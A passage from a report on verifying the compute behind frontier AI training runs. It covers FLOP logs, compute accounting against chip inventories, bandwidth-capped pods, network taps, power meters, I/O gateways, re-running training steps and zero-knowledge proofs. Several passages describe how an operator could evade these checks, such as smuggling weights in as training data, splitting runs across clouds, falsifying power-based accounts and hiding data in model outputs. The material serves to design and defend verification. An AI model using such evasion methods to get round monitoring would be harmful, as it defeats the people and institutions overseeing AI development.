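Messages within a server can be much smaller and more frequent, so the log could easily be larger than the data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips. If each of the 2,500 servers counted as one source, the log would shrink to about 70 kilobytes.

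Resets also make the log larger because each one starts a new session. With about 576 restarts in 60 days, resetting every accelerator each time would create 11.5 million sessions and a log of more than 300 megabytes. An operator would probably reset only the machines that join and accept a slightly higher count for the others.

The log is small because it records only how much work each source did. A record of every program would support many more kinds of check, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would produce 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, assuming ten programs a second and one kilobyte to describe each. For the example run, that comes to

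20,000 × 10 KB/s × 60 × 86,400 s ≈ 1.04 petabytes.

Petrie and Aarne's rate of ten programs a second may be too low. A 14-second training step with 2,000 kernel launches would average 143 a second. At one kilobyte each, the record would grow to about 15 petabytes, though it should compress well because the steps are so repetitive. Even at ten programs a second, a million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes of records a second, too much for every device to keep a complete copy, so the accelerators would have to divide up the work of checking the record.

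### Data from outside the cluster

An operator could train a model in one building, save its weights without a certificate, and load them in another building as "training data". The new cluster's log would then omit the earlier training. To prevent this, the Interlock has to treat anything without a certificate as outside data and request its history.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the Interlock hash incoming data and log the hash and the amount of data. An auditor could later certify that they had inspected the data with that hash and found that people had written it, perhaps by checking a random sample and where it came from. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, but the log would include their running total so that they could not add up to a large amount.

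A limit on the amount of data would not be enough, because a large model's training text can take up more space than the model itself. The 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example take up 68 terabytes, while a full checkpoint of the trillion-weight model takes up 14 terabytes and its weights alone about two.

If an operator placed those weights in the training data unaltered, they would make up about 3% of it. An auditor who inspected 100 random pieces would have about a 95% chance of finding some of them. Weights encoded as ordinary-looking sentences would be much harder to recognise.

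An operator that does not want an auditor to read its data could instead prove that the data is old. The auditor would confirm only that a hash of the data existed several months earlier, or the operator could point to the hash in a public blockchain. Suppose the system stops each workload at 10²⁶ operations and accepts unexplained data only after three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations by chaining workloads would then take at least 30 months. Honest developers would face the same waiting period for any recent data they did not want to show an auditor.

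Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop two clusters from secretly working on one model at the same time. The Interlock would hold outside data in a buffer before passing it on. For text, the buffer could be small, since the example cluster reads only about 13 megabytes a second.

The delay may give weaker protection than hoped. Adding five seconds to a 14-second training step makes it only about a third longer, which some operators might accept. Training methods that exchange results once every few hundred steps would hardly be affected. But the delay would be a nuisance for accelerators that answer users or do reinforcement learning with outside software, because they constantly exchange data with the outside world.

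### What the count includes

The log gives an upper bound on the operations that could have contributed to a result. Even a short message from one accelerator to another carries the sender's whole session count. If all 4,608 replacement GPUs had spent 30 days on other jobs and joined the run without a reset, they would have added 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to the total, more than a tenth of the run.

Overcounting does not weaken a claim that a model is below a limit, and it gives operators a reason to reset machines properly. But the log is poor evidence that a model used *at least* a certain amount of compute, because an operator could inflate the count by having busy chips send trivial messages.

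Petrie and Aarne acknowledge one possible exception to the upper bound: work towards messages that a chip never sends. For example, a developer may use 100 accelerators to generate reasoning examples for a new model and keep only the best ones. If 40 of the accelerators produce nothing worth keeping and send nothing, their work never enters the log, though the European guidelines would count it. But if an accelerator generates nine bad examples and then sends a good one, its count includes all ten.

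The logged total can also be too high for legal purposes, because it includes every operation the hardware performs. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), hardware utilisation is easier to measure than model utilisation, which depends on the number of tokens processed. The gap between the two can be large when GPUs recompute activations, because repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per weight per token to the usual six.

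If the example run worked this way, only 7.8 × 10²⁵ of its 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations would count under the European guidelines. That figure is below the American thresholds, so whether the American laws cover the model could depend on how a regulator treats the repeated work.

If an older model generates training text inside the system, the log attached to that text includes the operations used to train the older model as well as those used to generate the text. If a developer's models all learn from their predecessors, each new model's total would therefore include the totals of all the earlier ones. The European guidelines count only the operations used to generate the text.

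A verifier could correct for this if it had the detailed log, rather than a single total, and knew which sessions belonged to the older model. It could then leave those sessions out, or keep them in where a law counts the compute behind a preceding model. But the detailed log also reveals how many accelerators the developer used and how it divided the work between them, so the system might have to apply the counting rule internally and sign only the result.

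### Where the log could be kept

Current accelerators do not have an Interlock, and the only working prototype Petrie and Aarne mention is a device that takes high-resolution power measurements. They think deployment could take two to four years if the new parts were easy to integrate with existing hardware. Otherwise, it would have to wait until chip designers built the parts into new accelerators.

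An Interlock on the network card, the preferred location, would miss data that travels over NVLink. If one GPU passed a result to another over NVLink, and the second GPU sent it to a different rack, the log on the second GPU's card would leave out the first GPU's work. To include that work, the card would have to treat all the GPUs on a scale-up fabric as one source and collect meter readings from each.

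Software could keep a less secure version of the log on today's hardware. Attested software in the confidential VM could count the operations in each program sent to the GPUs and prepend the log to outgoing gradients. This would not stop an operator that could break the CPU's protection or move data over a connection the software did not control.

Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on a related approach. In EQTY's version, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded on the machine, and a session key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor could use the record to verify which checkpoint each stage of training started from, but would also need detailed logs of the developer's software and data.

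## Checking that no chips or work were left out

Even a perfect meter on every listed chip could not rule out that other chips took part, because each valid report is evidence only that its own chip did. The FLOP log partly addresses this by flagging data that arrives without a history, but only chips that keep a log can flag such data.

To check completeness, the verifier needs a second figure from a different source. Similarly, a tax inspector who suspects a shop of hiding sales learns more by comparing its receipts with the stock it bought and the stock it has left than by studying the receipts more closely. For a training run, the equivalent of stock is computing time.

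### Comparing certificates with an inventory

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues call this comparison *compute accounting*. One version uses chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip for one hour:

1. Trusted software on the operator's machines signs a *workload certificate* for each job, recording what ran and how many chip-hours it took.
2. The verifier adds up the certificates for a given period.
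3. From a separate inventory of chips, the verifier works out how many chip-hours the operator had available.
4. The operator explains the difference.

An operator that withholds a certificate only makes the difference larger.

In the 60-day example, the chips supply 28.8 million chip-hours. Suppose the certificates cover 26.5 million. The other 2.3 million are 8% of the total, and at the run's usual speed they represent

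2.3 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The certificates cover 9.54 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than the American threshold of 10²⁶. If the chips spent the missing hours on the same model, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁶, and the laws apply.

Baker and colleagues also suggest two ways to stop certificates from going missing. A chip could store a count of its issued certificates where the operator cannot edit it, and sign the count when the verifier sends a nonce. Or it could limit its own functions until the verifier confirms that a certificate has arrived. Both methods need system software that the operator cannot switch off or replace unnoticed, but today's GPUs let their owner decide whether to use confidential mode. Open-source software can already produce a limited kind of certificate that ties a model to the code and data used to make it, but it cannot show that an operator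 has handed over every certificate.

### Idle time, repairs and repeated work

Even an honest operator will have some missing time. At the failure rate assumed earlier, the example cluster restarts about 576 times in 60 days. If each restart stops all 20,000 chips for ten minutes, the run loses 1.92 million chip-hours, which would explain more than four-fifths of the missing time. The verifier cannot confirm from the membership list that the working chips were idle during each restart, so it would need other evidence, such as power readings.

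Spare chips make the gap larger. A reserve of 500 adds 720,000 chip-hours to the inventory over 60 days, even if the operator uses only a few of them. The simplest remedy is to keep spares unplugged. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart note that a chip without power cannot train anything, and that a verifier can probably check that a chip is off without seeing the operator's code.

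Chip-hours are easy to count, but they do not show how hard the chips worked. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak, depending on the hardware, the type of work and the quality of the software. An operator could therefore declare a slow job, run it efficiently and use the time saved for something else. To limit this, the verifier can credit each job only with the time that an efficient operator would have needed:

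chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Each chip in the example has a peak of 9 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40% utilisation, the declared 9.54 × 10²⁵ operations account for all 26.5 million certified chip-hours. If the verifier believes that a good operator could reach 50%, the same operations account for only 21.2 million. This change in the verifier's estimate alone raises the unexplained time from 2.3 million chip-hours to 7.6 million.

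An honest operator with mediocre software could fail this test. Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by assuming a level of utilisation that operators can reach in practice, not the theoretical limit. The verifier could also help an operator improve its software. Between rival states, this would be a technology transfer, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the state receiving the help might pay.

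Recomputation causes a similar mismatch. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, including the repeated work. An operator that used the extra operations on another model could give the same explanation. The verifier could ban recomputation, but Baker and colleagues expect this would make training substantially less efficient. A fixed allowance would reduce efficiency less. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the operations a model needs, so the verifier could accept up to a third extra and ask about anything more.

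### How large a gap a rule can tolerate

The acceptable gap depends on how close the declared total is to the threshold. In the example, the certificates leave room for another 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations before the run reaches 10²⁶. The verifier does not know what the chips did in the unexplained hours, so it should assume that they ran at their peak. On that assumption, the operator can leave at most

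(4.6 × 10²⁴) / (9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 511,000 chip-hours

unexplained, or 1.8% of the total. If the verifier accepts the explanation about restarts, 380,000 chip-hours remain and the claim holds. If it also has to count the 500 spares as possibly active, the claim fails. The calculation also relies on the 40% utilisation figure for the certified hours.

Under a rule against undeclared training, it also matters whether a whole second model could be trained in the gap. At peak speed, the gap's 2.3 million chip-hours supply 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the European threshold, but at the example's usual speed they supply slightly less than the threshold.

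The limit should be a number of operations rather than a share of the fleet, because even a small percentage can be far too generous for a large company. One percent of SpaceXAI's planned 1.44 million GPUs, at the speed of the chips in the example, would perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, almost three-quarters of the example run.

It should also apply over a long period, because small gaps add up. A verifier that overlooks 4 × 10²⁴ operations every month overlooks 4.8 × 10²⁵ in a year. Baker and colleagues point out that work done during unexplained time in known data centres could add to the output of unknown ones. They suggest a buffer. If a rule forbids undeclared work above a certain amount, for example, the verifier could test for half that amount in known data centres and half in unknown ones.

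A gap above the limit does not prove that anyone cheated, so the verifier needs a procedure for investigating it. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. The verifier could then inspect the suspect site more intensively or ask for information that normally stays secret. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. An operator might also try to split one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones, which partial penalties could discourage.

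### Counting the chips

Someone other than the operator has to compile the inventory, or it will repeat the operator's omissions. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues would trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, possibly exempting people who own only a few.

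Attestation could make such an inventory more useful. NVIDIA's records could in principle provide a list of the keys in each operator's chips. A verifier could compare that list with the keys that appeared in the run's evidence. It would then know which chips were missing, not just how many, and could ask the operator to produce them.

Nobody outside the industry knows where most of the world's AI chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centres it had identified held 15% of the total, although its search covered only large facilities.

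The example run uses about 0.1% of the world's chips, so an inventory that missed 1% of them could miss ten clusters that size.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. They expect governments could follow every new chip from these factories to a monitored data centre. Governments would then need one large search at the start of an agreement to find the chips already in circulation.

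The search for hidden chips becomes harder as smaller clusters become sufficient to train dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres look more like other buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records. As dangerous models need less compute, they expect this search to become unworkable before the other tasks in enforcing an agreement.

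Even a system that captures all the traffic in and out of a known data centre, such as the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), does not cover undeclared chips elsewhere. Some rules can be checked with only an inventory of chips. If a treaty limited how much computing power each party could own, the verifier would need to count chips but not know what they were doing.

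### Chips that could not have joined the run

The verifier can also reduce the amount of computing time that needs explaining. Chips in standard training exchange huge gradients with each other, while chips that answer users' questions exchange mostly text with the outside world. A group of chips with only a very slow connection to everything else can therefore still answer questions but cannot usefully take part in a large run.

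O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of this idea. In a *fixed set*, the chips in a group, or pod, have fast links to each other and very limited links to anything outside. With an *adjustable cap*, a chip isn't tied to particular other chips, but it checks the cryptographic identity of each chip it connects to and refuses to connect to more than a set number. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change that number.

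Scher and Thiergart calculated a possible limit for fixed pods of 128 H100s, using published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Every 6.2 seconds during training, each pod had to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients and receive the same amount. The table compares this with the other data rates in their calculation.

| Use of a 128-chip pod | Data rate in one direction |
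|---|---|
| Standard training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Reading users' text | 85 kilobytes per second |
| Writing answers | 17 kilobytes per second |

Standard training needs to communicate about 1.5 million times as much data as reading text does. Scher and Thiergart then allowed for newer training methods that need much less communication, and chose a limit that would still make training about 100 times slower. They present the figures as illustrative because developers' private methods and future research could change them.

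The limit could be built into special network equipment with a slow setting and a fast one. Inspectors and cameras would check the setting, and nobody would need to see the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years.

Limited pods could greatly reduce the number of chips whose compute a verifier must fully account for. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 chips and keeps 80,000 of them in 625 limited pods. The verifier can rule out those 80,000 as members of a large joint run without knowing what they did, so disputes about their utilisation or recomputation no longer matter. It needs a full account of only the other 20,000.

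The limits also have drawbacks. At the slow setting, a pod would take about 75 days to load the Llama model, so the operator would need regular periods at full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours, and the verifier would have to watch them closely. Models that produce images or video might exceed the limit even when nobody is training anything.

Failed chips are a particular problem for fixed sets. At the same failure rate as before, a pod of 128 chips has a failure about every 16 days. If it could never accept replacements, it would lose around 20 chips in a year, or about a sixth of its capacity. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken hardware securely as an open question.

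An adjustable cap makes it easier to replace failed chips, because a one-for-one replacement doesn't raise the total. With Scher and Thiergart's network equipment, a technician could swap a chip inside the pod while the pod's outside connection stayed slow, though inspectors would want a record of the swap.

It is also unclear which part of a cluster should enforce a cap. O'Gara and colleagues explain that management software can monitor the whole cluster, but an operator may be able to tamper with that software. Network cards and switches are harder to replace with altered versions if they have their own secure hardware, but each one receives information only about the devices directly connected to it.

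Work done in pods with slow links may also count toward a legal total. Based on the Llama figures, a pod of 128 chips can generate about 8,000 tokens a second. In 60 days, 625 pods could generate 26 trillion tokens without exceeding the proposed limit, more than the 17 trillion in the earlier trillion-weight example. If a developer trained a new model on that text, the European guidelines could count the operations used to generate it. The verifier would then need certificates for the limited pods too.

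A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore uses both approaches. Operators would declare their chips' work, and an international body would have some of it rerun to check the declarations. The treaty would also allow limits on the speed and delay of connections between chips, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training.

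### Runs that cross sites and companies

Both compute accounting and connection limits become harder to apply when a run has no clear boundary. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which uses computers that community members contribute.

Some frontier training already spans several data centres. Google trained its first Gemini models this way, using groups of 4,096 of its own chips. Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates of 12 to 19 such groups, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. The connections between the data centres were fast enough to average gradients at every step, as in a single cluster. OpenAI later pretrained GPT-6 Astra at a single site, so not all developers have adopted multi-site training.

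Much larger arrangements seem possible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a 2025 feasibility study that gave the example of 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, that would together draw 10 gigawatts. The study concluded that such a network was technically feasible and would let developers train larger models than the power supply at any one site allowed.

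Decentralised runs are much smaller. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents. Developers used low-communication methods to train a larger decentralised model, Covenant-72B, in 2026, which has 72 billion weights judging by its name. Rahman reports that they compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

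Many of these runs use DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Averaging every 100 steps instead of every step makes communication 100 times less frequent. A 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, does not require the sites to stay synchronized and can combine different types of chip. A verifier might then have to combine evidence from several manufacturers, each with its own root certificate and reference values.

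Because of these methods, connection speed is a poor guide to which clusters belong to a run. A more reliable test is whether results from one cluster affected the weights in another, however slowly they travelled. The encrypted-cluster protocol described earlier could help, because a device needs approval to read another's data at any connection speed. To account for compute, the verifier would have to combine the membership lists and inventories from every site and check that they cover the same period.

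Training can also be divided over time. Suppose a developer trains a model with one cloud company, moves it to a second and finishes with a third, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each. All three companies may have complete and accurate records, but none sees the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Each certificate could include hashes of the weights at the start and end of its stage to connect the stages. The end hash of one stage should match the start hash of the next. Routine changes to the weights would need certificates too, since even saving them in a different number format changes the hash.

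Cloud companies already hold some of the records needed to link the accounts. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, note that these companies record which hardware a customer ordered, how long the customer used it, how much data went in and out, and how much energy the hardware used. They propose that the companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of names. The central body could then link jobs that look separate to each company.

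Seferis and Fist judge this probably feasible without new hardware, partly because they expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be able to host frontier training. Their method depends on cloud companies keeping records of their customers' work. A developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself, so the verifier would still need attestation and an independent inventory. The companies would also have to report across borders, and Seferis and Fist see the politics of that as the main obstacle.

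Rahman warns that if low-communication training keeps improving, a system that monitors only large clusters could miss large runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers monitoring smaller clusters or limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, but warns that a lower size limit would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive. Some critics think that no limit would be low enough. They argue that training AI is just one use of distributed computing, so governing it would require control over distributed computing in general. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position, and accepts that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

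## Checking the total from outside the chips

Compute accounting needs two independent figures. If both come from the chips' own signatures, one firmware flaw could falsify both. Several researchers have designed ways to check a run with equipment that the verifier supplies or can inspect. These methods would not depend on NVIDIA's signature, but inspectors would have to make sure the operator could not bypass the equipment.

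### Tapping the links between servers

A *network tap* copies the data crossing a link without interrupting it. Stock exchanges already use taps to record and timestamp their traffic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues outline how a verifier could use them on a training cluster:

1. Inspectors fit a tap to the links of every accelerator or server, and seal it so that tampering would leave traces.
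2. The taps log random samples of the data going in and out, including the programs sent to the GPUs.
3. The verifier re-runs some of those programs on secured computers to confirm that they do what the operator says.
4. The verifier checks that the logged data fits the declared training code and that the cluster ran nothing else.

Nobody has yet worked out how to do step 4. The verifier could predict the traffic from the declared code, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic.

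A tap right next to the GPU would capture the most data, but it would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary NVLink connections or inside the package that holds the GPU and its memory. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and use more open standards, but a tap there misses everything the GPUs exchange within a server or rack. Each of these taps would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, and a complete record from one tap on each of the example run's 2,500 servers would take up about 22 exabytes a day, so the taps would have to record only a sample.

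Training is harder to tap than inference. Cankaya's Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* explains that a verifier can fence off a few hundred inference chips and tap only their outside links, which carry mostly text. In training, the fence may have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps must handle gradients and checkpoints, probably by copying random samples of the light in the optical fibres. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating whether simple splitters can do this reliably at these links' speeds.

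A tap can provide a much simpler figure without anyone interpreting the data. In standard training, the servers exchange gradients at every step, so the number of exchanges gives the number of steps. With B tokens per step and S steps, the earlier formula for a dense model becomes

C ≈ 6 · P · B · S

At 14 seconds per step, the example run takes about 370,000 steps. With a trillion weights and about 47 million tokens per step, this gives the expected total of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. If the operator ended its record after 57 days to stay below the American thresholds, the taps would count about 18,500 more steps than the record shows. The verifier would still need another way to check the size of the model and the batch.

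Taps also conflict with GPU confidential computing, because they capture only ciphertext when the servers encrypt their traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could release the keys only to chips it supervises, or leave confidential mode off during normal work. Counting steps might still be possible with encryption on, since the size and timing of the exchanges remain visible.

### Measuring power and other physical signals

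Electricity meters cannot read the operator's data, which makes them easier to accept than taps. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling, CPUs and network equipment. Meters on the power supply to each server are more precise. To measure each GPU separately, engineers might have to redesign the server and insert thousands of small devices between the chips and their power supplies.

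The simplest use of a meter is to show when a server was running. In the example, meters could confirm that the chips were idle during restarts, because power would fall across the cluster for ten minutes at a time. They would also show whether the 500 spare accelerators had stayed off.

Converting power into operations is much less reliable, as the tests on two V100s showed. Baker and colleagues describe a further trick that works even if the verifier knows exactly how much power each job needs. Suppose the power reading from server 1 fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while the reading from server 2 fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs 200 operations of B on server 1 and 200 of A on server 2, but declares 100 of A on server 1 and 100 of B on server 2. This false account fits both readings and hides half the work. The verifier can prevent this by rejecting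 any account in which the operator could have done more of both jobs by swapping them between servers.

Sensors could also record a job's *physical signature*, such as its power use over time. The verifier would run the declared job on similar hardware and compare the two signatures. An operator might defeat this check by running the job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, but Baker and colleagues do not know how feasible that is.

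Both sides have to trust the sensors. The verifier needs seals, cameras and searches for hidden cables or unmetered generators. The operator needs assurance that the sensors are not being used to spy, so inspectors could read them on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. Ordinary meters exist, but nobody has yet shown that a sensor system can account for a training cluster's work when the operator is trying to cheat.

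### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A verifier could also monitor only the cluster's boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four co-authors, describes a gateway that hashes all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. An operator could still run undeclared work inside, but would have great difficulty getting the results out.

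The gateway sends the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the matching data. A secure facility then repeats the declared computation to check whether the output exactly matches what left the building. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false.

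Even with hashing, the operator could still hide messages in the details of network packets. The gateway therefore overwrites the fields a sender can normally choose, such as port numbers, with random values. Each side supplies a random number and commits to it before learning the other's, so neither can control the random values. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little information.

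The team estimated the storage cost for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each send users 2,000 tokens a second. With about 200 bytes of formatting around each token, the cluster would send 40 gigabytes a second. Storing a year of this traffic would require about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

These are calculations, because the team has not built the gateway. Its Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic in the estimate. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the team expects a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

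The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's own answers. Tiny numerical differences can change which token a model produces, so a check that tolerates them leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, an operator could leak the two terabytes of weights from the trillion-weight example in less than five days. An operator who faked hardware failures instead would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

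A cluster used only for training sends out few answers, but its checkpoints may have even more room for hidden data. If the verifier could reproduce a checkpoint only approximately, one freely chosen bit per weight would be enough to hide 125 gigabytes in a trillion-weight model. To close either leak, the verifier must reproduce the computation exactly. The boundary record cannot show the total number of operations, but it makes undeclared work on a known cluster much less useful.

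### Running parts of the training again

The idea of checking a run by repeating part of it predates the current proposals. In 2021, researchers proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which a developer saves regular checkpoints and a verifier repeats the training between randomly chosen pairs of consecutive checkpoints. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed adapting this to check compliance with AI rules. Chips would occasionally log the weights in their memory, and inspectors would check that the developer's record of the run accounted for those weights. Baker and colleagues would also allow the logged values to come from network taps, so the check need not depend on the chips.

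A match shows that the declared code, data and starting checkpoint lead to the declared result, but not that the operator obtained the result that way. For example, an operator could submit "training" code that reads finished weights hidden in the data and copies them into the model. The verifier would reproduce the result even though no training had taken place. An operator could also present parts of two different runs as one. Only the point where they join would be wrong, and a verifier that checked ten of 1,000 segments at random would have a 1% chance of testing it.

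The verifier can make such forgeries harder by requiring the starting weights and the order of the training data to be random and not chosen by the operator. On every checkpoint, it can also run tests that need little compute, checking that the model fits its most recent training data best, as models usually do, and that its weights haven't suddenly jumped. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Reinforcement learning poses a particular problem because the model generates its own training data during the run, so nobody can fix the order beforehand.

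For checking the total, re-running has an advantage over attestation because the verifier can leave the GPUs' performance counters on in its own cluster and count the operations in each sampled step. If the sampled steps average 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations and the taps counted 370,000 steps, the total is about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

The verifier could use a small cluster. With 128 similar GPUs, enough for one copy of a trillion-weight model, it could process the batch shares of the example run's 156 copies one after another. Each step would take about 36 minutes, so repeating 100 steps would take two and a half days.

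An operator may try to explain away chip time by declaring calculations that it never performed. Its code might contain operations that do not affect the result, and the verifier would count them when it ran the code. Baker and colleagues suggest having a compiler and an AI model search the code for unused calculations, but they consider this attack harder to counter than declaring the same job twice.

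#### Getting exactly the same numbers

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. GPUs normally add in whichever order is fastest at the time. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce the order for inference, even without identical hardware, if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work and the size of each batch.

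Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with four billion weights, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed. Another system, Verde, gets identical inference results on several types of NVIDIA GPU by fixing the order of the additions. Training adds the backward pass and the exchange of gradients between servers, which these demonstrations do not cover.

### Proving sampled steps without revealing them

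To have its training re-run, an operator must bring its weights, data and code to a facility that the verifier helps to secure. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, could avoid this. Earlier estimates suggested that proving an entire training run this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a much cheaper method. The GPUs train in the usual way, and the operator proves only the small samples that an auditor selects:

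1. Before training, the operator publishes a single hash covering a private specification of the training procedure, the starting weights and the dataset.
2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. The operator publishes these as a chain, while taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
3. Once the record is frozen, the auditor reveals a random number it had committed to earlier. This number determines which steps and results the operator has to prove.
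4. The operator repeats those calculations and proves that they follow from the published hashes and match the traffic on the network.

If 1% of a set of results has been changed, the auditor has about a one in 10²⁰ chance of missing the change after sampling 4,605 entries. A single altered step is much easier to miss. If the auditor samples 1,000 of 100,000 steps, it has only a 1% chance of picking the altered one, but one step adds very little to the total.

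#### How the proof limits the total

Each proof also updates a running total, F(t), and shows that it is within a published limit:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ limit

The number of operations per step, F_step, comes from the private specification, so the auditor learns that the run is below the limit without learning the model's design. If the specification leaves out recomputed activations, the total would be closer to the European definition than a hardware count would be.

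An operator that wanted to understate its compute could secretly train a larger model, take more steps or use more data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a check for each. A larger model would not fit the shape of the published weights, and extra steps would show up as extra exchanges on the taps. To find extra data, the auditor asks to see that sampled inputs belong to the published dataset. If the operator used α times as much data as it declared, Q random samples expose it with a probability of

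1 − α^(−Q)

Two samples are enough to detect a tenfold understatement of the total with 99% probability, and seven are enough for a twofold one. In the example, the operator could get below 10²⁶ operations by hiding less than 4% of the run. Detecting that with 99% probability would take about 130 samples, which is still a small number.

#### Costs and missing pieces

For a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, costing about $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one calculation would cost up to $12. Proving a full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Mixing small and large checks would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget.

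Making the training exactly repeatable lengthened each step by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s with a seven-billion-weight model, with the largest increase for the longest texts. This is the main overhead the team measured on GPUs. It estimated most of the others. The team expects a total overhead of about 2% to 10%, excluding tensor parallelism. For tensor parallelism, the existing repeatable settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth in large exchanges within a server, but the team thinks a custom program could recover most of that bandwidth.

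The design covers only pre-training dense models on one site. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres or traffic over NVLink. The riskiest missing piece is a proof of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates gradients. Nobody has produced one for a full language model using the GPU's real arithmetic, and a fundamental obstacle there would force the team to redesign the protocol.

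Hardware errors would also cause false alarms. At the rates the team cites, random faults would corrupt results about 290 to 2,900 times in the example run's 28.8 million GPU-hours. A single error looks just like deliberate tampering, so the auditor would need a way to recognise suspicious patterns.

The team estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, if work on its 13 open problems goes well. It expects special verification chips to take six to ten years.

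### Whether rivals need a chip they both trust

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build a complex chip that two hostile states can both trust. An attacker can alter the chemical makeup of a chip's transistors without changing the chip's layout, and this is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for inspecting nuclear weapons and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

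Each side would bring its own computers. Both would receive the same data, and no result would leave the secure facility unless they agreed. Both sides would have to trust only simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

Even an untrusted GPU could do the heavy calculations. A small trusted computer would give it the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer. Without that answer, the GPU could not fake a match, so it would have to do the calculations.

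On-chip methods give the most direct view of the code and data. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually have the smallest margins of error, because outside methods have to infer what the chips did. A reliable counter on the chip could show whether the example run exceeds the American thresholds, which the best power estimate could not. Outside methods also rely heavily on physical security. Cankaya's design needs control over everyone who enters the data centre, sensors for radio and sound signals, and filters or jamming to block hidden communication.

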